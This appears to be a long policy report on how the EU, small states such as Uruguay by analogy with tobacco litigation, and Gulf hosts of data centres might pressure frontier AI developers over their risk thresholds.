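Hungary has gone furthest. In October its government circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts would work with developers during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop a model they judged dangerous. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the plan on 1 December at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently proposed bringing independent experts into development and testing, but argued that voluntary promises were not enough.

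The proposal makes one small demand and one very large one. Amodei has already committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, so admitting European experts might require the company to give up little beyond some confidentiality. The power to stop a model would take from the company the decision its risk thresholds are meant to settle, which is whether a model can go ahead. Most frontier development takes place in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter a company's offices, so the EU would have to make access to its market depend on a company's consent. That would require new legislation, and developers would have to believe that the EU would shut them out if they refused.

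### Whether European rules spread

A stricter European threshold would protect people elsewhere if developers adopted it worldwide, as the Brussels effect would lead one to expect. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread worldwide because firms find one product standard cheaper than several. Foreign governments do not have to agree. The effect requires only a strict rule, the capacity to enforce it, a market that companies will not abandon, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions.

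For AI, the dispute is over that last condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) sets out both sides. Christoph (2026) starts from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data. After that, they had no reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the legal minimum. Running two standards costs little because the company has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

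Iradukunda (2025) replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for its signatories. Christoph partly agrees, accepting that rules for frontier models might shape practice everywhere if they eventually require changes to the model and the EU specifies them early enough.

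The answer differs from one safeguard to another:

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous biology from training data | The model | Only by training a second model |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | The model | Yes, but the second version would need its own tests |
| Protecting the model against theft | Every stored copy | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
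| Identity checks and monitoring for misuse | The service around the model | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Reports to the AI Office | Documents | Yes |

Iradukunda's argument works well for the first three rows and Christoph's for the last two. A threshold can trigger any of these safeguards, so its effect abroad depends on which ones the developer has attached to it. Pausing training would affect every market, but a developer that has to delay a release in Europe could still launch elsewhere.

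### What developers have done so far

The companies' compliance documents mostly support Christoph. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 supplemented the Preparedness Framework without changing it. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July OpenAI also explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. A company can write such an explanation without changing its practices.

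Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, as does the Code. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. When California and the EU have similar requirements, an outsider cannot easily tell which one a company is responding to, though California may well matter more to a company based in San Francisco.

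Developers have also withheld products from the EU or released them there later. In September 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until February 2025. Both decisions came before the Code and neither involved a risk threshold, but they suggest that a developer facing a burdensome European rule might withhold or delay a product there and still offer it elsewhere.

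Google DeepMind provides the best evidence for a Brussels effect on thresholds. In September 2025, two months after the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four mandatory risks, the company's safety framework added a threshold for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The framework isn't limited to Europe. DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research on manipulation and may have been planning it anyway, so the timing at most suggests that the Code had an influence.

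OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, but OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared, and Anthropic later loosened its commitments to delay. A stricter biological or cyber threshold that a developer credited to the Code would be much stronger evidence for Iradukunda's claim, but none of these changes was of that kind.

European rules can also spread when other governments copy them, but few have so far copied the relevant duties. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which include risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. A developer would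 therefore face few legal obstacles to evaluating its models less thoroughly in the other nineteen jurisdictions.

### American pressure

The American government objected to European technology law well before the AI Office gained its powers. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named France's Mistral AI among the possible targets. A week later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen much of the EU's technology legislation, from entering the United States.

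The Commission answered that Europe had a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. After the visa ban, it said it would respond quickly if it needed to defend that right. It also kept fining American companies, including Google, which it fined €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business. Fortune (2026) reported billions of euros in further fines on large technology companies in the last week of July 2026.

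高 reports that an amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. European companies had also asked for delays, so American pressure alone cannot explain the change. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

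Most of the American threats were aimed at digital taxes and at laws on online platforms and competition, but they still affect how developers judge the Commission's threats over AI. The Commission can defend a fine for withholding documents as routine law enforcement. It would provoke Washington far more by taking an American company's best model off the market over a disagreement about acceptable biological risk. Europe also needs American chips for its own AI plans. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile for similar reasons. If the companies agree, they will think the Commission is unlikely to take a model off the market, which is the measure that could move a threshold.

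American policy has since become less uniformly hostile to safety rules. In September 2026 the Trump administration used a G20 meeting to urge other countries to avoid Europe's approach. Virkkunen told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that the two sides often ended up addressing the same safety concerns anyway. By then the administration was working on its own rules for testing models. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hoped to discuss it with Congress but expected it to take time.

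Von der Leyen has also been conciliatory towards the developers. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reports that in September she invited them to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Developers that want to slow down may welcome help getting their rivals to do the same. But the invitation contained no threat, and the companies would still decide how far to slow down.

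By early December 2026, enforcement had increased disclosure by requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions that their voluntary documents had left open. It had not visibly changed access to models, deployment terms, how thresholds were set or their levels, although the Code may have encouraged Google DeepMind to add its threshold for manipulation.

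## Tobacco packaging: Uruguay and Australia against Philip Morris

The EU can press developers because its market is large. Uruguay has only about 3.4 million people, but it made Philip Morris, one of the world's largest tobacco companies, change how it sold cigarettes there. It also won the lawsuit that followed. Australia defeated similar challenges to a stricter law. Both cases are relevant to AI because each government acted largely alone against a company with customers worldwide.

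### Uruguay's two rules

In 2005 Uruguay banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packs because they suggested that some cigarettes were safer than others. Companies could still sell variants in different colours, and health officials thought smokers took the colours to mean the same thing as the banned words. In August 2008 the health ministry therefore limited each brand to a single version. Philip Morris kept Marlboro Red and withdrew Marlboro Gold, Blue and Fresh Mint. In June 2009 a presidential decree enlarged the health warnings from 50 to 80 percent of the front and back of the pack.

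The first rule led Philip Morris's Uruguayan subsidiary to drop seven of its 13 variants. Those seven had made up about a fifth of its sales in the country, according to ICSID's *Award* (2016), the ruling of three arbitrators at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

In February 2010 Philip Morris used its Swiss companies to bring a claim under an investment treaty that Uruguay and Switzerland had signed in 1988. Such treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a government before arbitrators instead of relying on its courts. Philip Morris argued that the two rules had destroyed the value of its trademarks and treated it unfairly. It wanted Uruguay to withdraw the rules or pay at least $22.3 million plus interest.

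### Why the arbitrators sided with Uruguay

The tribunal dismissed every claim in July 2016. Philip Morris had argued that each withdrawn variant was a separate investment, and that Uruguay had in effect expropriated all seven. The arbitrators looked at the subsidiary's business as a whole and found it was still profitable. Its gross profit was higher than before 2008 in every year from 2009 to 2013 except 2010. They also held that a state owes no compensation when it regulates in good faith and without discrimination to protect public health.

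The treaty guaranteed investors "fair and equitable treatment", which rules out arbitrary measures. The arbitrators accepted that Uruguay could just as well have chosen 75 or 85 percent for the warnings, but wrote that "some limit had to be set" and left the choice to the government. Uruguay didn't have to prove that its rules had reduced smoking, only that they were reasonable when it adopted them. A government defending a particular test score as the threshold for a dangerous AI model could use the same argument, since any score would be somewhat arbitrary.

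Uruguay had done little research of its own and relied on the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with 180 parties. The convention's guidelines recommend warnings that cover more than half of the pack, and as much of it as possible. The arbitrators held that a country with limited money and expertise could rely on the evidence behind the convention without repeating the studies. They also used the convention as a guide to what was reasonable, although Switzerland had never ratified it.

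The limit of one version per brand had weaker support. No other country had tried it, and the convention did not mention it. Gary Born, the arbitrator Philip Morris appointed, dissented on this point. He noted that the rule first appeared in a draft on 28 July 2008 and that the ministry adopted it three weeks later, with no record of serious study. He thought it too broad, because it banned variants that misled nobody, and too narrow, because a local company could sell similar packs under different brand names. The majority agreed that the ministry had not researched the rule's effects in detail, but found it reasonable anyway. No arbitrator found the size of the warnings unfair.

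### What the defence cost and who helped to pay

Uruguay spent $10.3 million on the case and Philip Morris spent $16.9 million, including their advances towards the tribunal's costs. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million of Uruguay's costs and all of the tribunal's costs, which were about $1.5 million, so Uruguay also got its advances back. If the two sides advanced equal amounts, Uruguay was still about $2.6 million out of pocket after winning, before counting any outside help.

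On the same assumption, Philip Morris's total bill was about $24.6 million, more than the $22.3 million in damages it sought, before interest. It could not have known it would lose, and a win might have recovered its legal fees. Even so, the claim makes more sense if the company expected to gain something besides damages. *Smoke signals from Uruguay* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2010) quotes a statement by Uruguay's lawyers, Foley Hoag, that Philip Morris hoped to deter other countries from taking similar measures.

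It may have come close to deterring Uruguay. The government took more than six months to hire outside lawyers. The Conversation's *Philip Morris gets its ash kicked in Uruguay* reports that the government was considering weaker warnings until international health groups stepped in, and argues that Uruguay could not have won without their money and political support. En Segundos' *Uruguay derrota a Philip Morris* (2016) reports that Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charity, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids gave the legal team money and technical help. Neither Bloomberg nor Uruguay disclosed the amount. The World Health Organization and the Pan American Health Organization also sent the tribunal written evidence supporting the rules.

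In 2015 Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation created a permanent fund for governments in the same position. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Anti-Tobacco Trade Litigation Fund*, a government can apply if a company or another state has challenged its tobacco laws in an international trade tribunal. The fund pays only the costs of the case. A small state that regulated AI would probably need a similar backer, because the leading developers could easily afford a lawsuit of this size.

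### Australia and plain packaging

Australia went further than Uruguay by requiring plain packaging, which removes logos, colours and brand images and leaves the brand name in a standard font on a drab green-brown pack. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth Australia* (2016), the government announced the policy in April 2010. Parliament passed the law on 21 November 2011. Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, filed its claim the same day, according to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*. The company brought the claim under an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia.

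The Hong Kong company had acquired the Australian business only after the government announced the policy. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015) dates the group's application for Australian approval to January 2011. The tribunal ruled that using the treaty in this way was an abuse of rights and refused to hear the claim, so it never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty.

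Tobacco companies had already lost in Australia's High Court in August 2012. A third challenge came through the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only governments can bring a case. *Addressing NCDs*, a commentary on trade law and health, describes how industries encourage governments to file these complaints on their behalf. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia argued that Australia's law broke trade rules, and a WTO panel ruled against them in 2018. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* reports that in June 2020 the WTO again found that the law was likely to improve public health and did not unfairly restrict trade. That decision ended the last challenge, ten years after the government announced the policy.

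### Delay in other countries

Neither government suspended its rules while it fought these cases, and Australia's plain packs reached shops in December 2012. The litigation seems to have caused more delay in countries that Philip Morris had not sued.

The most direct evidence comes from South Africa. *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health* draws on interviews with 36 officials, campaigners, academics and industry representatives in 2019 and 2020. Trade officials said the government had held back its plain packaging rule for about two years to see how Australia's cases ended. One official said that if the investor had won there, "you could just see them lining up in South Africa". The government did not want to spend money on a law it might have to reverse.

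The interviews also suggest that the threat of an investor's lawsuit works only on officials who know about it. Most of the officials who dealt only with food and alcohol had never considered such a lawsuit, and they worried more about the WTO. No interviewee described a definite case of a food or alcohol company threatening to sue as an investor.

*International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*, a wider review of 89 publications, cites reports that several countries delayed plain packaging during the Australian dispute. It also cites a 2014 study by Crosbie and Glantz, which concluded that tobacco companies had delayed large picture warnings and plain packaging for more than a decade by threatening intellectual property claims. The companies' own lawyers had repeatedly advised that the agreement they relied on gave them no protection.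 The review found little direct research on delay, partly because laws that governments never passed are hard to study.

*Public health round-up* reports that six more countries had introduced plain packaging by mid-2018, namely France, Hungary, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. *Plain packaging of tobacco products* (Cohen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) set out lessons for others that were preparing to follow. The first six were all fairly wealthy and could afford to defend themselves while the trade dispute was still open, whereas South Africa waited. This difference in wealth fits what the South African officials said about cost, though it may not be the only reason.

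### Why Uruguay could hold its position

Philip Morris wanted to keep selling cigarettes in Uruguay. It closed its factory there in 2011 but continued to import cigarettes from Argentina, and its market share was about 14 percent in 2013, much as in 2008. The single-version rule removed variants that made up about a fifth of its local sales, and some people who had smoked them presumably switched to its other products. If it had left, it would have lost all its sales there. British American Tobacco, which had a much smaller share, withdrew in 2010, though a distributor still sold some of its cigarettes.

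The tobacco convention also helped, although it has no penalties for countries that ignore it. It gave Uruguay evidence and expert allies that the country could not have paid for itself. Other governments have used it the same way. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* lists successful defences in Sri Lanka, Kenya, Brazil, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

Finally, Uruguay could enforce its rules in shops. The health ministry sends inspectors all over the country, and they need only look at a pack to check it. Enforcement was still imperfect. Monte Paz, the local company that dominates the market, brought out the similar packs that Born complained about. In 2012, 29 percent of smokers in one survey still described their brand as "light", "mild" or "low tar".

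### A small state regulating AI

A small state would have much less to withhold from an AI developer. The developer in the earlier bargaining example earned 100 units a quarter and would lose 30 by delaying its new model worldwide for three months. If a small state supplied 0.1 of those 100 units, or 0.4 a year, it would have to shut the developer out for 75 years before the lost sales matched the cost of the delay. If it asked instead for an on-screen warning that cost 0.05 units to add, excluding the developer for one quarter would be enough, as long as the developer was sure the exclusion would happen. These numbers are also invented, but the gap between the two demands is so large that more realistic numbers probably would not close it.

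The state would also have less evidence to rely on. Even Philip Morris agreed that smoking is dangerous, whereas experts disagree about how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. A small state could cite the EU's Code of Practice for the kinds of risk that developers should assess, but the Code sets no capability level that the state could copy. International guidelines that recommended a level could help a great deal. They might help even if the United States rejected them, just as the tobacco convention helped Uruguay against a Swiss company's claim although Switzerland had not ratified it.

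Some rules would be easier to enforce than others. An official can open a chatbot and see whether it displays a warning, checks the user's age or refuses a dangerous request. But the official could not learn by using the chatbot what test result would have led the developer to withhold it. That would require access to the developer's test results and internal decisions, or help from someone who had seen them.

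The tobacco rules also applied only to packs sold within each country. Philip Morris could keep selling Marlboro Gold elsewhere, and the rules did not change the cigarettes themselves. A warning or age check on a chatbot would likewise leave the model unchanged. A risk threshold is more like a limit on the nicotine in every cigarette Philip Morris made worldwide, which neither country attempted.

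### Whether copying by other states could do more

Plain packaging spread because governments copied Australia, not through a Brussels effect. As more governments copy the rule, it can cover many more smokers without changing the cigarette, because the company can print different packs for each country.

Copying could do more for an AI threshold, because a delay in training or releasing a model everywhere costs the developer the same however many states demand it. Twenty states of the size in the example would together supply 8 units a year, so they could match the 30-unit cost of the delay by excluding the developer for just under four years. The states would still go a long time without the best models, and the developer would have to believe that all twenty would hold out.

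The first state to act would be in the weakest position, with only its own market to withhold. A company also has most reason to sue that state, because a victory might discourage the rest. Australia, a wealthy country, took this risk with plain packaging. Uruguay's advisers had considered the policy in 2008 and decided the country was not ready for it. A wealthy middle power could likewise act first on AI, and later adopters could then point to its experience and any court victories.

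### Treaties that companies could use against AI rules

An AI developer could bring a claim like Philip Morris's if a treaty protected its investment in the country. Many treaties define investment broadly. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that the United States left before it was signed, covers any asset that involves a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or an assumption of risk. A data centre or a local subsidiary would probably qualify, and a trademark might. A developer that only sold subscriptions from abroad would have a weaker case.

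An American developer cannot rely on the CPTPP directly, but it might sue through a subsidiary with real business in a member country, as Philip Morris did through its Swiss companies. The Australian case suggests that the developer would need to set up this structure before it could foresee the dispute.

The reasoning in the Uruguayan case would protect some AI rules better than others:

| AI rule | Closest tobacco parallel | Main weakness in a treaty claim |
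|---|---|---|
| On-screen warning or age check | Larger health warnings | Few, if local companies must comply too |
| Ban on one model while older ones stay on sale | Withdrawal of seven variants | Little agreed evidence for where the state drew the line |
| Exclusion of a developer from the market | None, because Philip Morris stayed | The developer loses its whole local business |

Excluding a developer is the threat most likely to affect its risk threshold, but also the hardest of the three to defend. The arbitrators ruled for Uruguay partly because Philip Morris was still making money. A state that excluded a developer could argue that it was protecting the public in good faith, but it would also have to show that it was not discriminating against foreigners. That might be awkward for a middle power with no frontier developer of its own, whereas Uruguay's rules also applied to a domestic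 company, Monte Paz, which was several times larger than Philip Morris in the local market.

Governments can also sign contracts that limit their freedom to regulate. The review of investment research describes a deal in which Laos sold its state tobacco company and promised to freeze tobacco taxes for 25 years. The tribunal in the Uruguay case held that investors cannot normally expect the law to stay the same, but said that promises of this kind might be an exception. A state eager to host a data centre might agree to a similar clause about AI rules.

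Trade agreements could limit what regulators may inspect. As signed, the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 prevents Canada and Mexico from demanding a program's source code or the algorithms in it as a condition of sale. It makes an exception for specific investigations, so a regulator could probably examine a model after an incident but might struggle to require the code of every model in advance. It is unclear whether a model's trained parameters would count as source code.

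A government could also argue at the WTO that an AI rule restricts trade more than necessary. The United States has less need to bring a formal case, since it has already threatened tariffs over European digital laws.

Another state could still lose a similar case, because later tribunals do not have to follow the Uruguay ruling. Paul Reichler, who represented Uruguay, warned in the International Bar Association's *Landmark ruling brings end to six-year battle between Uruguay and world's largest* that the result did not show that all was well with the system. A small state considering an AI rule would therefore have to weigh the chance of losing and the likelihood of spending millions of dollars even if it won.

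Uruguay and Australia changed the tobacco equivalent of deployment terms, one of the five objects of bargaining. Uruguay also removed some cigarette variants from sale, which is close to a change in access. Neither dispute changed anything equivalent to disclosure, the procedure for setting thresholds or the level of those thresholds.

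## Data centres in the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to supply AI developers with the computing power that trains and runs their models, which is harder to replace than the smokers tobacco companies could have lost in Uruguay and Australia. A host state, meaning one with AI data centres on its territory, could in principle cut off their electricity or seize the machines. Whether such a threat could change a developer's risk threshold depends on how much of the developer's computing power is in that state and on which of the two would lose more from a shutdown.

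### What the Gulf offers and what it has built

Both countries have empty land, cheap energy and state-owned funds that can pay for construction early. American developers are short of power at home. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, a share projected to triple by 2028. It also reports that slow permits and crowded grids held back new sites.

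The Gulf states can also build quickly. Workers began clearing land at the largest site, in Abu Dhabi, in June 2025. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, projects that the first two buildings will be running 18 months after that.

The whole campus is planned to have a capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it will use nuclear, solar and gas power, and nearly half the world's population lives close enough for fast service. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is building the campus. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI that will cost about $30 billion.

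Little or none of the UAE campus was running by late 2026. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts (MW) as due that year. Epoch AI's directory listed no operating capacity there on 23 November, although its newest satellite picture was a year old. According to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), all the UAE's existing data centres together had 476 MW of capacity, less than a tenth of what is planned for the full campus.

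Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, intends to build more than 6 GW of data centre capacity. In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The projects under way are much smaller. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that builders had started on the first 100 MW of a campus on the Red Sea coast. In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of extra capacity, with about 27,000 Nvidia chips. It planned the first installations for the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

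| Project | Planned size | Position in late 2026 | Known user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | First 200 MW due by the end of the year | OpenAI |
| Humain at Oxagon | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | See below |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | Installation due to begin | Unnamed American customer for 50 MW |

The 50 MW figure comes from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Oxagon is part of Neom, a new development on the coast. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) identifies the customer as a Dutch company that rents out computing power. A frontier developer might rent from Nebius, but it could then look for another provider without negotiating with the Saudi government.

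OpenAI is the developer with the most at stake in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total capacity at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would have been 10.5 percent of that. But OpenAI's capacity had been tripling every year, and it had committed to roughly tripling its spending on computing in 2026. If capacity also tripled, it would reach 5.7 GW by the end of 2026, and the same 200 MW would be 3.5 percent of the total.

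Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028. By then OpenAI should have much larger sites in the United States. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by late 2028 a single American site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. The figure for all of Stargate UAE is 2.0 million.

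Saudi Arabia could matter more to Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. In November 2025 xAI and Humain announced a 500 MW data centre in the kingdom. With the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI expects of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, it would hold the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s, slightly more than xAI's total stock at the end of 2025. With the higher figure projected for the whole of Stargate UAE in 2028, it would hold the equivalent of about a million. xAI would depend substantially on Saudi Arabia if Humain finished the site before xAI had grown much elsewhere, but Humain's announcements in the autumn of 2026 were for far smaller blocks of capacity.

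### Licences, security and who runs the machines

The UAE and Saudi Arabia cannot equip their data centres with Nvidia's best chips without an American export licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, American controls can cover goods made abroad with American technology. In late 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

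Under Humain's October plan, 27,000 chips would use 84 MW. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 109 MW, a little over half of what Stargate UAE needs to open. Epoch AI refers to reported agreements under which G42 or its American partner Oracle could acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year, enough to open the site. A yearly allowance would also give Washington regular opportunities to refuse further chips.

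The department made the 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The details of these requirements matter for working out what a host may do with the chips, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing those details.

The terms for the Abu Dhabi campus are clearer. G42 builds it and runs it with American companies, and the computing is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The American and Emirati governments also agreed to tighten checks on customers' identities, and the UAE promised strict measures to stop the technology from reaching anyone else. The companies announced that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the Stargate UAE cluster. To stop a particular model from running there, an Emirati official would therefore have to go through American operators or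 interfere with the building from outside.

The UAE also had to make concessions to the American government to get access to the chips. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

All of these conditions are meant to keep chips and models out of the wrong hands. The published terms do not set a capability level at which OpenAI must add safeguards, and they do not give either host a say in how OpenAI chooses one. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 came closer to addressing risk thresholds in 2024. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the two companies gave both governments a binding assurance that they would follow best practice in developing and deploying AI responsibly, but their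 public account of the assurance does not mention any threshold.

### The obsolescing bargain

A host country that accepts poor terms at first may be able to improve them later. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, explained why in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company digs, it can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine will offer low taxes. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes, demand a share of the business or take it over, because the company would lose even more by leaving. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal loses its force once the investor has built.

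Saudi Arabia's takeover of Aramco is one of the best-known examples of a host country gaining power over foreign investors. American oil companies once owned all of Aramco, which pumps Saudi Arabia's oil. The Saudi government took a 25 percent share in 1973, raised it to 60 percent in 1974 and had bought the rest by 1980. Gulf leaders know this history very well. Aramco now holds 49 percent of Humain, the Saudi AI company, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

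The Gulf states would struggle to repeat it with data centres, partly because much of the money at risk is their own. Vernon's argument applies when a foreign investor has capital it cannot withdraw. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, which would make OpenAI a tenant. Epoch estimates the cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion. If the owner wrote that off evenly over five years, an empty site would cost it about $1.5 billion a year. G42 may therefore need OpenAI more after construction than before.

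Humain is in a similar position. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) also reported. According to Nexithon Technologies, about $293 million is for chips for 25 MW, and about $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 GW. That works out at $11.7 million per megawatt for the chips and less than $0.4 million for the grid. The grid resembles Vernon's mine because it will last for decades and nobody can move it, but it accounts for little of the cost per megawatt.

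Nexithon Technologies argues that whoever controls the connection will set the terms for everyone downstream. Those terms could well include rents and electricity prices, but a developer with sites in several countries would have much less reason to let its landlord set its biological or cyber risk threshold.

The chips, which are the expensive part of a data centre, lose their value quickly. Suppose the UAE seized the first 200 MW at the end of 2026, and Washington then refused to license any more chips. The seized chips would equal about 3.5 percent of OpenAI's capacity, on the estimate above. If OpenAI tripled its capacity again in 2027, that share would fall to 1.2 percent by the end of the year. By contrast, the Saudi government could still be selling oil today from a field it took over in the 1970s.

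OpenAI could also move the work to another data centre by copying its models over a network. Users in the region might get slower answers, and OpenAI would need spare machines elsewhere. Those could be hard to find in a year when every developer is short of chips, so a sudden shutdown would disrupt its work for a while.

The earlier bargaining example, in which a three-month delay cost the developer 30 units, gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the developer's revenue of 100 units a quarter falls in proportion to the computing it loses.

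| Share of computing in the host state | Loss per quarter | Shutdown needed to match the cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 3.5 | More than two years |
| 10.5 percent | 10.5 | Almost nine months |

Even these figures overstate the host's leverage, because the developer would drop its least valuable work first and start looking for replacement machines on the first day. A credible threat to shut the site for three months could still win a minor concession, such as a promise to keep government data inside the country.

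### The war of 2026

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes, disrupted computing in the Gulf. Iran retaliated against Gulf neighbours that host American forces, and in March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people told Reuters that the map was right and that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

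The UAE has since been redesigning the campus. According to The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread most of it across the country instead of building it all on one 26-square-kilometre site. They are considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase should go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Humain told Al-Eqtisadiah that it was on schedule.

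Before the fighting, CSIS had warned that data centres in the Gulf would face the same dangers as the region's oil plants. In 2019 drones hit two Saudi oil-processing sites and disrupted nearly half of the country's oil production. In 2024 damage to four cables under the Red Sea interrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

The war weakened the hosts' bargaining position. Blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and backup power add costs that offset some of the advantage of cheap energy. Because a missile could knock out a site in Abu Dhabi, a developer with a site there has good reason to keep spare capacity elsewhere, which would also protect it if the UAE threatened to switch the site off. The Gulf states also depend on American forces for much of their defence, so the war has made it riskier for them to quarrel with Washington over how an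 American company tests its models.

Despite this, the region still has value to developers. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*), which suggests that it has not given up on the UAE.

### Gulf money inside the developers

Gulf states may also gain influence by investing in developers. Lee reports that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 came to about $50 billion, so the round could pay for roughly five to seven months of computing, though not all of the money would come from the Gulf.

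Gulf funds own parts of several frontier developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and later in xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic. Humain announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, a stake that became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged.

These stakes seem to carry few formal powers. The companies' funding announcements mention no board seat or special vote for a Gulf fund. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Musk controls SpaceX. Even an ordinary board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic would not let a fund rewrite a risk threshold on its own.

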